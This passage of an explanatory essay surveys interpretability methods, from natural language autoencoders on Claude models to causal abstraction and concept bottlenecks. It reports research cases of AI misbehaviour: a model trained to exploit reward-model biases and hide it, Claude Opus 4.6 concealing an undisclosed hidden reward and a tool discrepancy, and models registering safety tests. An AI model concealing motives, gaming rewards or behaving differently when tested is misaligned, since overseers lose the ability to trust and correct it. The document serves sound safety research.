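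1. The researchers run the original model on a text and save h, the list of activations at one layer for one token.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to rebuild h.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h - R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructor's output.

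The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 - (average of ‖h - R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h - h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

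An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text. To get these summaries, they ask another Claude model to guess what a language model would be tracking at that point. This first stage gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have helped explain some strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the reply began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

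In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. A user would have assumed the tool produced the answer.

### An audit with and without the tool

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions could help an auditor find a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor, an AI agent, succeeded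 if it discovered that the model's odd habits came from knowledge of the biases.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor, without access to the training data, succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found a description that linked the chocolate to known biases in reward models.

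This is an improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The autoencoder helped the auditor connect the habits to a common cause but did not help it find many more of them. The tool also raised the success rate of auditors that could search all the training data. It did not help those that could search only data from the first stage of training, because a simple search of that data found the invented documents almost immediately.

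The descriptions may also contain information that did not come from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its own weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to find the motive, but it matters to anyone asking what produced a particular answer.

### Why good reconstruction isn't proof

A false description can still help the reconstructor. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. The name would still steer the reconstructor towards activations for Korean history, which are roughly what it needs to produce.

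Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims from descriptions one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. False claims related to the text's subject helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. Reconstruction improved throughout training while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. If accurate reconstruction required true descriptions, that rate should have fallen.

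The two copies could also develop a private code. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction score rose. Paraphrasing the finished versions' descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so these versions seem to have avoided a private code.

Researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, but they have no similar record of the model's internal processing. They trust broad themes more than details, and they trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens, because both kinds were more often true of the input. Researchers don't know whether these kinds of claims are also more often true when they describe the model's processing.

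Even a true description of the activations doesn't show that they affected the answer, so the researchers also tested this by changing the activations. In the description for the carrot couplet, they replaced the rabbit with a mouse. They then rebuilt the activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's real activations. With this change, Opus 4.6 ended its line with "mouse" or a rhyme such as "house" about half the time.

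In an experiment similar to the hint test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than the couplet because the edit didn't supply a new number or a word for the model to repeat. However, the effect was fragile, and the original behaviour did not recur on Anthropic's public service.

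### Signs that a model registers a test

The most important use so far is in safety tests, which are informative only if a model behaves the same way outside them. According to Anthropic, the descriptions for Opus 4.6 indicated that it treated 26 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified as a test. The figure was 16 per cent in a test of destructive actions during coding, even though the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. In conversations with real users, the figure was below 1 per cent.

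Those percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any token's description referred to a test. In a simulation that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, this method found fewer signs of suspicion than appeared in the model's own text, because the sample often missed the relevant passage. Comparisons between the percentages are more trustworthy. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests lowered the rate or left it the same on all 11 tests the researchers tried.

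Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, also wrote that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also had an investigator examine each audit transcript using tools that look inside the model. A judge then scored how strongly the readings linked awareness of a test to something the model did. The readings showed this link in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

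The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't show how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because although a reading may link a choice to the model's suspicion that it was being tested, only an intervention would show whether the model would otherwise have chosen differently. One such intervention is to suppress the relevant activations and repeat the test.

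### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, a simpler tool that Anthropic introduced in 2026, lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how small changes in one layer's activations affect what the model computes later. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, then uses the average to translate new activations into words.

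Averaging can mislead. The scorer's derivatives with respect to income and job are (1, 1) for applicants with positive totals and (0, 0) for those with negative totals, so the average over equal numbers of both is (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for every applicant. In language models, some positions also give very noisy derivatives. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sort the activations into clusters, calculate a table for each, and combine the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. Their version more reliably finds the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

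The lens multiplies activations by one fixed table per layer, so it has much less room to introduce false details than a second language model does. But it gives words without the relations between them, so a reader who saw "reward" and "even" couldn't tell whether the model represented a reward for even numbers or for avoiding them.

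## Can a model's workings be stated as causes in human concepts?

A causal explanation of a model states, in words people already use, how the output would change if something else changed. A list of the concepts the model represents doesn't show how any of them affects the answer.

### What makes an explanation causal

The most widely used account of causal explanation comes from the philosopher James Woodward (2003). On this account, X causes Y if an intervention on X that leaves Y's other causes alone would change Y. An explanation of why Y took a particular value consists of X's actual value and a general rule connecting X with Y. The rule must be at least roughly true, and it must give the right value of Y both for X's actual value and for some other value of X that would have made Y different.

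For the bank's scorer, we can define stability as income + job - 1, the total before the scorer replaces negative numbers with zero. The score then equals stability, or zero if stability is negative. This rule explains why applicant A, whose stability is 2, scores 2. It also correctly predicts that A would have scored 1 with a stability of 1.

A counterfactual explanation alone contains no general rule about how the model behaves. An applicant who hears that an income of £45,000 would have been enough will probably assume that more income always helps, which may not be true of that model. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people who see several Shapley explanations generalise from them, usually incorrectly.

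In one sense, researchers already have a causal explanation of every neural network, because the weights and activations account for everything a model does, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). But people lack an explanation at a level they can understand, and choosing that level takes some care. The paper uses an example from philosophy in which a bird learns to peck at anything red and then pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Explaining A's score by an income of exactly 2 and a job score of exactly 1 has the same fault, and stability is the better cause to name, because 1.5 on both would have given the same result.

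People want this kind of explanation because they can use it. A loan officer who knows the rule can predict the next applicant's score and object if the rule seems wrong. In medicine, an explanation in familiar concepts also lets doctors compare the model's reasons with their own. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) reviewed nine papers that tried to connect networks' internal representations with human concepts. The medical papers mainly looked for agreement with concepts doctors already use, as a reason to trust the model.

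### A concept can be present but unused

Finding a human concept inside a network is much easier than showing that it causes anything. The simplest tool for finding one is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the concept from the network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Given 1, 2 and 3, its first unit holds 1 + 2 = 3, its second holds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and its third holds 3. The output copies the second unit and ignores the others. Setting the first unit to 100 leaves the output at 6, so the output does not depend on the sum stored there. Yet a probe can read that sum perfectly from the first unit, so a researcher who relied on the probe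 might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, as a person would.

They found a similar gap in BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At nearly every place the researchers looked, probes could identify the relation between the two sentences' objects, such as "stale bread" and "bread". But when the researchers changed the activations, only a few of those places affected the answer through that relation.

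### Sensitivity to a concept

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, also starts from a classifier but connects the concept with the output. For the concept "striped", it works like this:

1. Record one layer's activations for pictures with stripes and pictures without.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. This gives a direction v in the space of activations, pointing towards "striped".
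3. For the picture in question, calculate

sensitivity = (gradient of the class's score) · v

A positive result for "zebra" means that pushing the activations slightly towards stripes would raise the zebra score. In the adding network, this calculation would correctly give zero for the first unit, because changing that unit doesn't change the output.

The result depends on which examples represent the concept. The scorer's gradient at A is (1, 1). If the bank's examples of stable applicants exceed its unstable ones by the same amount in income and job, v might be (1, 1), which would make A's sensitivity to stability 2. If the two groups differ only in job, v might be (0, 1), and the sensitivity would be 1.

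The method also has the usual weakness of gradients, which describe only the effect of small changes. An applicant with 0.25 on both inputs has a sensitivity of zero in either case, although raising both inputs to 1 would lift the score from 0 to 1.

### Building the concepts in

Researchers can instead force a network to use concepts that they have chosen. Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models for this purpose in 2020. Such a model has two parts, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes:

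c = f(x)

y = g(c)

The first part, f, is an ordinary deep network that turns the input x into a list c of concept scores. The second part, g, is a formula that people can read, usually a linear one with few terms, and its only input is the concept scores. A model for diagnosing skin cancer might first score a photograph for "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation", then calculate its diagnosis from those scores. A doctor who disagrees about the dots can correct that score and recalculate the diagnosis.

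*Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) explains how to convert an existing network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then retraining the network with an added penalty for getting the concepts wrong. Someone must choose the concepts beforehand and label them in all the training data, which is often expensive. The model also loses accuracy if the chosen concepts are irrelevant or leave out details that matter.

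A more serious problem is leakage, where the concept scores carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose a bank's network reads application letters and scores "steady income" from 0 to 1. Among applicants with a steady income, it could learn to give 0.9 to those from one postcode and 0.7 to those from another. Both scores mean yes, but g could approve only applicants who score above 0.8. The bank would then tell the refused applicants that their income wasn't steady enough, without mentioning their postcode.

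In March 2026, MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* reported on a version of the concept bottleneck that takes its concepts from the model itself. Antonio De Santis and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to extract features an image classifier has already learned. A language model that can process images names each feature and marks which training pictures contain it. The researchers then train a bottleneck on these labels and limit each prediction to five concepts, which leaves less room for leakage and shortens the explanation.

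This version was more accurate than other concept bottlenecks on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions, but less accurate than ordinary black-box models. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also reports that bottlenecks trained on random words instead of meaningful concepts still scored far above chance, so some of the accuracy must come from information that the words don't describe. The part that predicts the concepts is still a black box, and the researchers have no systematic way to tell whether it has learned the intended concept or something that merely accompanies it. A concept bottleneck therefore gives a reliable causal account of its last step, but the concept names in that account may be wrong.

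### Checking concept effects on edited text

Researchers can check a method's estimate of how much a concept affects a model's output by changing only that concept in the input. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this for restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 real reviews, changing only one of the food, service, ambience or noise each time. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes a review with terrible lobster but the same decor and waiter. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals, and five people gave each one a star rating.

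The effect of a change on a model is then

effect = output for the edited review - output for the original

Editing reviews to change the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's predicted ratings by 1.90. The same change to service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42, so BERT gave service more weight than people did. These are causal statements about the model in ordinary words, and they required only pairs of edited reviews.

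Such pairs are rarely available, so Abraham and colleagues tested how well existing methods could estimate the effects without them. These are the results for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Finds another real review with the desired qualities and compares outputs | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple formula from the four concepts to the output | 0.63 | 0.54 |
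| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with and without the quality | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Erases the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Trains a copy of the model to ignore the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity to the concept's direction | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit among concepts with Shapley values | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | | 1.00 | 0.67 |

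Matching was meant only as a simple baseline, but it had the smallest error in size and nearly the smallest in direction. TCAV did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, which doesn't account for whether the food is supposed to get better or worse, but INLP doesn't either, and its directions were the most accurate.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that a person's edit only approximates the text that would have existed if the concept had been different. For example, if gender affects people's education and work experience, changing a person's gender might also change the education and jobs on their CV. So they wrote causal models of how such concepts affect one another. They changed one concept, updated the concepts it affects, and had GPT-4o write the new text with the same fictional author and outline. They did this for CVs, interviews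 with nurses about workplace violence, and forum posts about illness.

The best of eight methods was again a form of matching. It ordered the effects of two changes correctly about 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would get about half. Asking a language model to write the edited text gave only 49 per cent, although this had beaten matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the way people edit, which the earlier test rewarded. The reversal also shows that "the effect of gender" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it includes effects that run through education. An auditor looking for discrimination may want only the direct effect, and then editing only the gender is the right test.

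*LIBERTy* also measured how strongly each model responded to such changes. On CVs, GPT-4o's predictions responded less to race, gender and age than the outcomes in the underlying causal model did. Toker and colleagues think this probably comes from GPT-4o's later training. In the interviews with nurses, however, GPT-4o responded to race more than any of the other four models did, and more than the causal model warranted.

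### Causal abstraction

The tests on reviews and CVs show what a concept does to the output but not the steps in between. Causal abstraction covers those steps as well. It is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one, and researchers have also used it to study weather and human brains. To apply it to a network, they need three things:

- **A high-level model.** This has a few variables that people understand and a rule for each. For the scorer, stability = income + job - 1, and score = max(0, stability).
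- **An alignment.** This assigns each high-level variable its own set of activations and translates their values into the variable's. In the scorer, stability corresponds to the total. In a large network, most activations correspond to nothing in the high-level model, and the analysis leaves them out.
- **Interchange interventions.** The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the activations for one variable with the values they take on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the same replacement in the high-level model and compares the outputs.

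Suppose applicant A is the base, with a stability of 2, and applicant B is the source, with a stability of 1. Copying B's value into A's computation makes the scorer output max(0, 1) = 1 instead of 2, and the high-level model also predicts 1. A's income and job score haven't changed, so the change in stability accounts for the whole drop.

The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if the two agree for every intervention that the alignment allows:

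translation of (network after the intervention) = high-level model after the translated intervention

The match is rarely perfect, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions for which the two outputs agree. Suppose someone forgets that the scorer replaces negative totals with zero, and proposes the simpler rule that the score equals stability. Using A, B and C (the applicant with 0.25 on both inputs) as both bases and sources gives nine combinations. The simpler rule is right for the six whose source is A or B, but when C is the source, it predicts -0.5 and the scorer gives 0. The accuracy is therefore 6/9, or 67 per cent. It would have been 100 per cent if the bank had tested only A and B, so a high accuracy means little without knowing which inputs the researchers tried.

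Interchange interventions also reveal the mistake that the probe allowed in the adding network. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If the network added the first two numbers and then the third, copying the first unit's value from the source run into the base run would give 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6, so the hypothesis is wrong.

They can also show where a network computes something. The bank's alternative program, total - min(total, 1), contains two intermediate numbers that might correspond to stability. For both A and B, min(total, 1) is 1, so copying that number changes nothing, which rules it out. Copying B's total of 2 gives 2 - 1 = 1, as predicted. The stability explanation is therefore true of both programs, even though they do the arithmetic differently.

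An attribution gives less information than an interchange intervention about the steps inside a model. Geiger and colleagues describe another small network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, in which one unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Integrated gradients assign 7 of the total 14 to each unit, which is correct but doesn't show which numbers each unit adds. Interchange interventions do show this, because the first unit's effect on the output depends only on the first two numbers of the source input.

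### Finding the right activations

For a very small network, researchers can check every case. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and computes whether both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, which record whether that pair matches. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and 531,441 of a base and two sources. The network and the high-level model agreed on all of them.

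A variable in the high-level model might not correspond to any single neuron in a trained network. Suppose one neuron holds stability + age and another holds stability - age. Stability is then half their sum, so to lower it by one and leave age alone, a researcher has to lower both neurons by one. Distributed alignment search searches for such combinations by using gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations after which swapping some of the new coordinates has the effects that the high-level model predicts.

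Early results on language models were partial. In the 2021 study of BERT, the high-level model was a set of logical rules for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT answered 88 per cent of a hard set of questions correctly, while a simpler network answered 46 per cent correctly. The researchers took 1,000 questions, tried all million combinations of base and source, and looked for the largest group of questions within which every swap gave the predicted answer. For BERT, these groups contained a substantial share of the questions for almost every variable. The simpler network's groups were much smaller. This supports the idea that BERT succeeded because it had learned something like the logical rules, but only for the questions in those groups.

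Engineers can also train a network to follow a high-level model, rather than look for one in a network that is already trained. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes doing this for BERT on the same kind of question, in the hope that BERT would solve the task perfectly if it fully represented the logical relations. Like a concept bottleneck, this training fixes which concepts a model uses, but it also fixes how they affect one another.

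### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and otherwise no. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. They considered four high-level models, all of which would answer every question correctly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not separate them:

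| Proposed method | Best interchange accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the amount is above the lower price, then finish the comparison | 90% | About 50% |
| Check the lower and upper prices separately, then combine the results | 86% | About 50% |
| Find the midpoint of the range and measure the distance from it | 70% | About 60% |
| Carry the two prices forward as a single range | 72% | About 60% |

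For example, suppose the base input has an amount of $2.00 and a range from $3.50 to $8.50. The amount is too low, so the answer is no. The source input has an amount above its own lower price. If the activations that the researchers found hold Alpaca's result for the lower check, copying them from the source into the base should change the answer to yes. The first two models predicted such changes well. They are compatible, since the first only leaves out one of the second's two variables.

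The rotation contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so the search might find a match that has nothing to do with how Alpaca works. Wu and colleagues tested this on a network of the same design with random weights. The best accuracy was 69 per cent, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero whenever they changed the task slightly. In Alpaca, by contrast, an alignment they found using prices of $5.49 and $8.49 worked equally well for $2.51 and $5.51, and accuracy dropped by only a few points when they added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no. These checks are better evidence than the 90 per cent figure, which is the highest from many layers and positions.

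The high-level models always answer correctly, so they don't explain Alpaca's mistakes. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the version with two checks still had an accuracy of 71 per cent. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca probably uses the same method on those questions and narrowly misses the right answer.

Researchers have since intervened on much larger models, but usually to test a single causal link rather than a whole high-level model. For example, changing "reward" to "penalty" in Claude Opus 4.6 tested only whether the represented reward affected the choice between odd and even numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the realistic aim for large language models as approximate causal abstraction, in which the high-level model only has to match the network closely enough.

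A failed search is also hard to interpret. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a network may represent a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or it may use a method that nobody has thought to test. Both are more likely in a model that does many things than in one that compares prices.

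## Is a causal explanation unique, and does the model share our concepts?

The bank's scorer passes every interchange test for the explanation that stability, income + job - 1, determines the score. It also passes them for a different explanation:

threshold = 1 - job

score = the amount by which income exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't

On this account, the bank requires a minimum income and lowers it for people who have been in their job longer. Applicant A has an income of 2 and a job score of 1, so A's threshold is 0. A second applicant has the same income but no time in the job, so their threshold is 1. Inside the scorer, the threshold corresponds to the product w2·job, so we test the explanation by copying that product from the second applicant into A's computation. The scorer then gives 2 + 0 - 1 = 1, which matches the threshold explanation's prediction of 2 - 1 = 1.

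The two explanations are compatible, since one describes the total and the other a term in it. But they would give a borrower different ideas of what the bank values. In the first, income and time in the job are interchangeable signs of stability. In the second, the bank judges people on income and is stricter with newcomers. In a third explanation, income sets a minimum time in the job. We can't use interchange interventions to choose between them because all three are true of the scorer.

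### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers searched in two directions:

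- **From the network to an algorithm.** They tried every possible circuit and kept those that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. There were 85, and each had on average 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logical steps such as "and" and "or".
- **From an algorithm to the network.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

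When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

The first search uses a weak criterion, since it accepts any circuit that can compute XOR alone, even if the full network also relies on other parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring researchers to justify whatever an explanation leaves out. They count two explanations as conflicting if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons. The stability and threshold explanations conflict by that standard, so the totals overstate the real disagreement. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed the kind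 of test that researchers use on language models.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

When researchers tested how Alpaca compares prices, they searched only for rotations of its activations, which are a kind of linear alignment. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five conditions:

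1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition means that the activations identify the input, so an alignment can act as a very large lookup table. For each combination of base and source, it looks up the algorithm's answer and supplies activations that produce it. The third condition guarantees that such activations are available. The alignment is then finding the answers, although the explanation credits the network with doing so. The bank's scorer doesn't meet the second condition, because the total doesn't identify the inputs. A has the same total as someone with an income of 1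 and a job score of 2.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such an alignment, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned, then names the other. When the alignment was a neural network, it reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. These models had random weights and couldn't do the task, so they fail the fifth condition and the theorem doesn't cover them.

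### An intervention that opens an unused path

Linear alignments can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an intervention can change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the bank's scorer had two more activations:

- x is 1 for homeowners and -1 for tenants, but no later step uses it.
- y is always 0, but the scorer adds it to the total.

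Home ownership has no effect on this model's scores, but suppose a search selects the sum x + y as the variable for owning a home. A researcher copies the sum from a homeowner into a tenant's computation and leaves the difference x - y unchanged. The tenant starts with x = -1 and y = 0. Changing the sum from -1 to 1 while keeping the difference at -1 gives x = 0 and y = 1, so a tenant with a positive total gains a point. This is the effect the intervention would have if the model rewarded homeowners. However, the score does not change when the researcher copies both x and y, or records the tenant as a homeowner in the input, which shows that the model does not reward home ownership.

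Distributed alignment search found such a direction in an MLP layer when a model had to name who received something. The direction seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier research had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that did carry the order, in the activations that pass from layer to layer, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They expect misleading directions to be common in language models.

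Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments. According to Méloux and colleagues' summary, they also argued that explanations found by this method still let people predict and manipulate a model. That is a good defence if the aim is to steer the model, but it doesn't help a tenant who wants to know whether owning a home would have raised their score.

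### Do the remedies work?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear alignments. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew, because they had trained them to use it. There were two candidates, which always give the same answer:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

In a network trained to use the first formula, linear alignments in the second layer matched that formula almost perfectly and the other only about 75 per cent of the time. In a network trained to use the second formula, they matched the first about 65 per cent of the time. With non-linear alignments, both formulas matched both networks almost perfectly. Restricting the alignments to linear ones therefore identified the right algorithm when the answer was known.

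However, it works only if networks store their variables linearly, and researchers have found some that don't seem to. In another of the experiments, linear alignments became much less accurate in a network's third layer, while non-linear ones stayed accurate. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether the third layer stored the variable in a non-linear form or the non-linear alignment was recalculating something that the layer no longer represented.

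Simplicity is a limited guide for choosing between explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise sound one. The simplicity of the alignment is more informative. An alignment with eight layers matched the largest language model almost perfectly throughout training, while alignments with only one or two layers came to match it perfectly as training went on. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and researchers never settled the same question about probes.

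Testing on new inputs rules out the most absurd result, the match with an untrained network. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the alignment and another to test it, that match disappeared. The trained network still matched perfectly with a non-linear alignment and fairly well with a linear one. This test doesn't require any assumption about how networks store variables, so researchers should use it routinely. But it can't always distinguish between rival algorithms. In the experiment with the two formulas, the inputs were random numbers, so the test cases were new, yet non-linear alignments matched both formulas.

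The three remedies rule out neither the stability explanation nor the threshold explanation of the scorer, because both use a linear alignment and a single variable and hold for every applicant. The remedies can remove false explanations, but choosing between true ones depends on what someone wants to know. A borrower who is thinking of changing jobs would probably prefer the threshold explanation, because it gives the income they would have to exceed if their time in the job went back to zero.

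### What the labels contribute

None of these tests depends on the word "stability". John Wentworth's forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* makes this point about causal diagrams, which people often regard as the model of a readable explanation. In a standard example, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Only the labels connect the diagram to pavements. With different labels, the same diagram and mathematics could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

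Wentworth argues that interpretability consists of connecting a model's internal variables with things in the world, and that a diagram's labels can hide that nobody has done this. A node labeled "tree" needs as much checking as a neuron that seems to respond to trees. The argument is weaker for a diagram's inputs, because if the season comes from a calendar, we know what it means. It applies fully to variables in the middle, such as stability. An applicant who started a job this morning on an income of 3 has a stability of 2, the same as A, but few people would call them equally stable. The variable would pass the same interchange tests if the bank renamed it "seniority". To check the name, we have to separately compare the variable with the cases that people would describe with that word.

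### The case for shared concepts

If a model divides up the world differently from people, some of its concepts may have no good label. But separate learners often arrive at similar representations, which is a reason for optimism. Induction heads appeared in transformers of many sizes, and the Clock and Pizza networks both placed numbers on circles, though they then added them differently. If certain concepts suit the subject itself, people and machines that learn it well should both find them.

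Chess is a good test of whether a model shares our concepts, because a program can master it without human examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. Many of these concepts became recoverable around the time its knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

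*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result for a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers may instead have already used this information and been working out a move. Both studies rely on probes, so neither shows that a network uses these concepts.

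Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reject the idea that larger models will converge on human concepts. They note that adding one meaningless word to a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, for reasons people can't follow. They also expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen as machines surpass people, since we don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't imply that shared concepts will disappear. AlphaZero plays far better than any person and still represents many human concepts. It could also have concepts that people lack, and similar networks could have them too.

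### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to people. They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations and found candidates in four steps:

1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
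2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction along which the activations were consistently higher (or consistently lower) for the preferred line, using as few neurons as possible.
3. They checked whether the concept was teachable. They trained an early checkpoint of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
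4. They kept a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They first solved about a dozen puzzles without help. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred play for the same puzzles, with no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

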